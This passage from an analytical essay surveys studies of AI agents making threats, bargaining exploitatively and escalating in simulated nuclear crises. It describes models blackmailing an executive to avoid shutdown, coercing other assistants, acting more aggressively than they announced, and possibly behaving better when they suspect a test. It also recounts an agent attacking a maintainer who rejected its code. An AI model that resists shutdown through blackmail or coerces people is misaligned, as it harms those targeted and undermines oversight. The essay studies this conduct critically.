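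The 53.5% also reflects insistence without threats, because two of the six models that played the first assistant insisted on their slot almost always without threatening the other assistant, even though the researchers had told them to coerce it. Across the study's coercion runs in all settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All 21 threats came in the scheduling task, and each was to file a negative review or report about the other assistant. In the study's tests of agents that review other agents' work, coercion could influence the reviewers' decisions, but less than persuasion or deception did.

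In all of these cases, the models were instructed to coerce. The results show that an owner can get some models to coerce others and that some models will largely decline, but they don't show how often any of them would make threats if told only to get a good meeting time. The researchers also did not control for the possibility that the models recognised they were being tested.

The way a target answers a threat depends on its instructions as well, as the surrogate-goal experiment showed.

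### Stronger bargainers without threats

An agent may extract a lot from a weaker one without making any threat. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more than 30 models play over 5,000 negotiation games, in which agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which projects to fund. They ranked the models by a public rating of general ability.

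More capable agents increased the total gain from a deal, but they also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative among the strongest current models. Replacing a weak agent with a stronger one may therefore leave the other side worse off, even if the two sides together gain. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability did not always help in highly competitive games either.

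*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis that describes the project, defines "exploitative" for the first two types of game by comparing each agent's share with the one it would get under the Nash bargaining solution. The thesis reports strong signs of exploitation in both item division and treaty bargaining. Zhang and colleagues differ on treaties, reporting that treaty bargaining held up better than the other games when agents differed in ability.

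The result matters for coercion because the Nash solution assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. In the earlier example, A could make B lose 4 by losing 1 itself, which raised A's share from 5 to 6.5. If A is also the better negotiator, it may get more than 6.5, and B may get less than 5 even if neither can harm the other.

However, general ability may not be the best guide to who wins. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between buyers and suppliers. Which company made a model was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than the model's capability ranking. But the owner's instructions about how patient to be had the strongest influence on how the gains were divided, accounting for 90% of the variation that the study could explain.

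An owner can freely choose how patient its agent is in bargaining. A firm that loses money with every day of delay can still tell its agent to bargain as if delay cost nothing. Schelling's motorist gains in a similar way by leaving a dispute to an insurer with different incentives. The best level of patience varied with the model and its role, so more patience was not always an advantage.

The buyers and suppliers reached a deal in 98.9% of their negotiations, compared with just over half of the scheduling talks in which one side was told to coerce the other. That instruction likely explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a price can change by small amounts, while two assistants with only a few possible meeting times have less room to compromise. The buyers and suppliers still took about three rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay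 destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

Training can also matter more than size. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers rewarded a mid-sized, 30-billion-parameter model for the money it made in negotiations. It learned to extract more than twice as much as far larger models, and it held its ground against opponents with hostile personalities. The model learned persuasion rather than threats, though small reinforcement-learning agents had already learned to extort in simple games. The result still suggests that an owner who wants a formidable bargainer doesn't need the most capable model available.

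### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Models make threats much more readily when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play these leaders in 21 crises. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each side then announced an action and secretly chose its actual one, from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

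Nobody told the models to make threats, but the scenarios encouraged it. In some, the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again, and 12 of the 21 games had a deadline. Making threats under these conditions is very different from turning to threats during routine work.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic strike or went further in 76%. The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

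| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models carried out few of their most extreme threats. Counting each side of each game separately, models reached the level of strategic threats in 18 of 42 cases and all-out war in three. Gemini chose all-out war once, while in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser option and an accident escalated it.

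At lower levels of conflict, the models often did what they had announced or more. Their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's matched in 84% of cases when the stakes were low. Once the conflict approached or passed the nuclear threshold, Claude went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its moves, so an opponent that treated its announcement as the worst it would do was usually wrong then.

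### Whether the nuclear threats worked

The threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts and demonstrations to actual strikes, for which he could observe the opponent's reply. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. If we treat each action as a demand, and a failure to de-escalate as a refusal, the demand was worth making only if the gain from success was more than three times the loss from failure. After actions that reached the level of tactical nuclear use, the share fell to 18%, so the gain would have to be more than four and a half times the loss.

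Even these successes were limited, because no model in any game chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Models that de-escalated only used less force. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game may also explain their refusals. Every game ended with a winner, and the models were playing leaders who had a great deal to lose by backing down. A target concedes when d is less than the harm it expects, and the models may have valued d very highly. If so, their refusals are weak evidence of how they would answer a demand for a discount or a different meeting time.

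GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and followed through, and its opponents learned that they could push it. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game it spent 18 turns building a record of restraint, then chose a large nuclear strike on the nineteenth.

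A leader about to lose everything at a deadline has much less to lose by striking, so its c is small and its threat is more believable. The deadline has the opposite effect in the chain-store paradox, where an ordinary chain never fights in the last town because it would still lose money by fighting. Gemini twice noted GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before GPT-5.2 struck. In these games, a reputation for restraint was a poor guide to behaviour once the incentives changed.

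Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side believed the other, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended in the seventh. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. With one game for each pairing, we can't separate the effect of credibility from that of the model's character. Payne gives a similar caution about deadlines, because he did not vary them separately from the scenarios.

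### One answer instead of a whole crisis

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single recommendations instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a state should escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country was seeking advice and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them.

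The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. These answers look far more restrained than Payne's result of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made roughly 31 choices in each. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap must have other causes. Payne's models faced opponents that were also escalating, and most of the models in the two studies were different. But GPT-5.2 was in both, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study.

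In the benchmark, models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use. The results don't show how believable those threats would be, because no question asked what the state should do after an opponent refused. They also don't show whether the threats would work, because the benchmark had no opponent to respond. The questions left out options such as private talks or conditional offers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

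The advice depended heavily on which state was asking. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea and in about 10% when it was the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the policies of real states, since several have said when they would or would not use nuclear weapons. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

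The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Alice could run a copy of Bob's agent to see whether a threat would succeed, but if a model's answers to threats vary in the same way, she would learn little from a single trial. She could still detect a tendency to give in by running the copy a hundred times and estimating q.

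In earlier, simpler war games, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models direct invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The later studies used newer models and found more variation between them, so it is too simple to say that language models escalate. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's behavior differed more between open-ended games and games with a deadline than the three models' overall behavior differed from one another.

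### Blackmail without instructions

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a model may turn to coercion by itself. Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Nobody tells it to use this information. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

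A model in this position is an unusually dangerous threatener because, if it is about to be shut down anyway, it loses almost nothing by exposing the affair. Since c is so close to zero, the threat is worth making unless the executive is almost certain to refuse. The model also has little reason to back down after a refusal, unlike most of the threateners in this account.

Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the model to avoid being shut down. The rates therefore show that models will blackmail under strong pressure, not how often they do so in ordinary use. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This is a reason not to assume that models behave better outside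 the laboratory.

Later Claude models behaved differently in *Inter-Agent Influence*, where Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made threats in less than 1% of runs even though the researchers had told them to coerce. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later models didn't face shutdown and their targets were other AI agents with no private lives to expose. A developer may well have trained its models to refuse an open instruction to coerce without removing their tendency to coerce when they face shutdown. To find out, researchers would have to put the newer models under similar pressure in a scenario new to those models.

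Cases outside experiments are harder to interpret. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a post attacking him after he rejected code it had submitted. If his account is right, the agent punished a refusal without first making a threat. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of such an act comes from the agent and how much from its owner's instructions, so the case is weak evidence of spontaneous coercion. The difference may hardly matter to the target. An agent can write a hostile post with little effort, while a volunteer may care a great deal about his reputation. His d/h is then small if all he has to do is accept some code, and other maintainers who hear about the attack may be more willing to accept agents' code.
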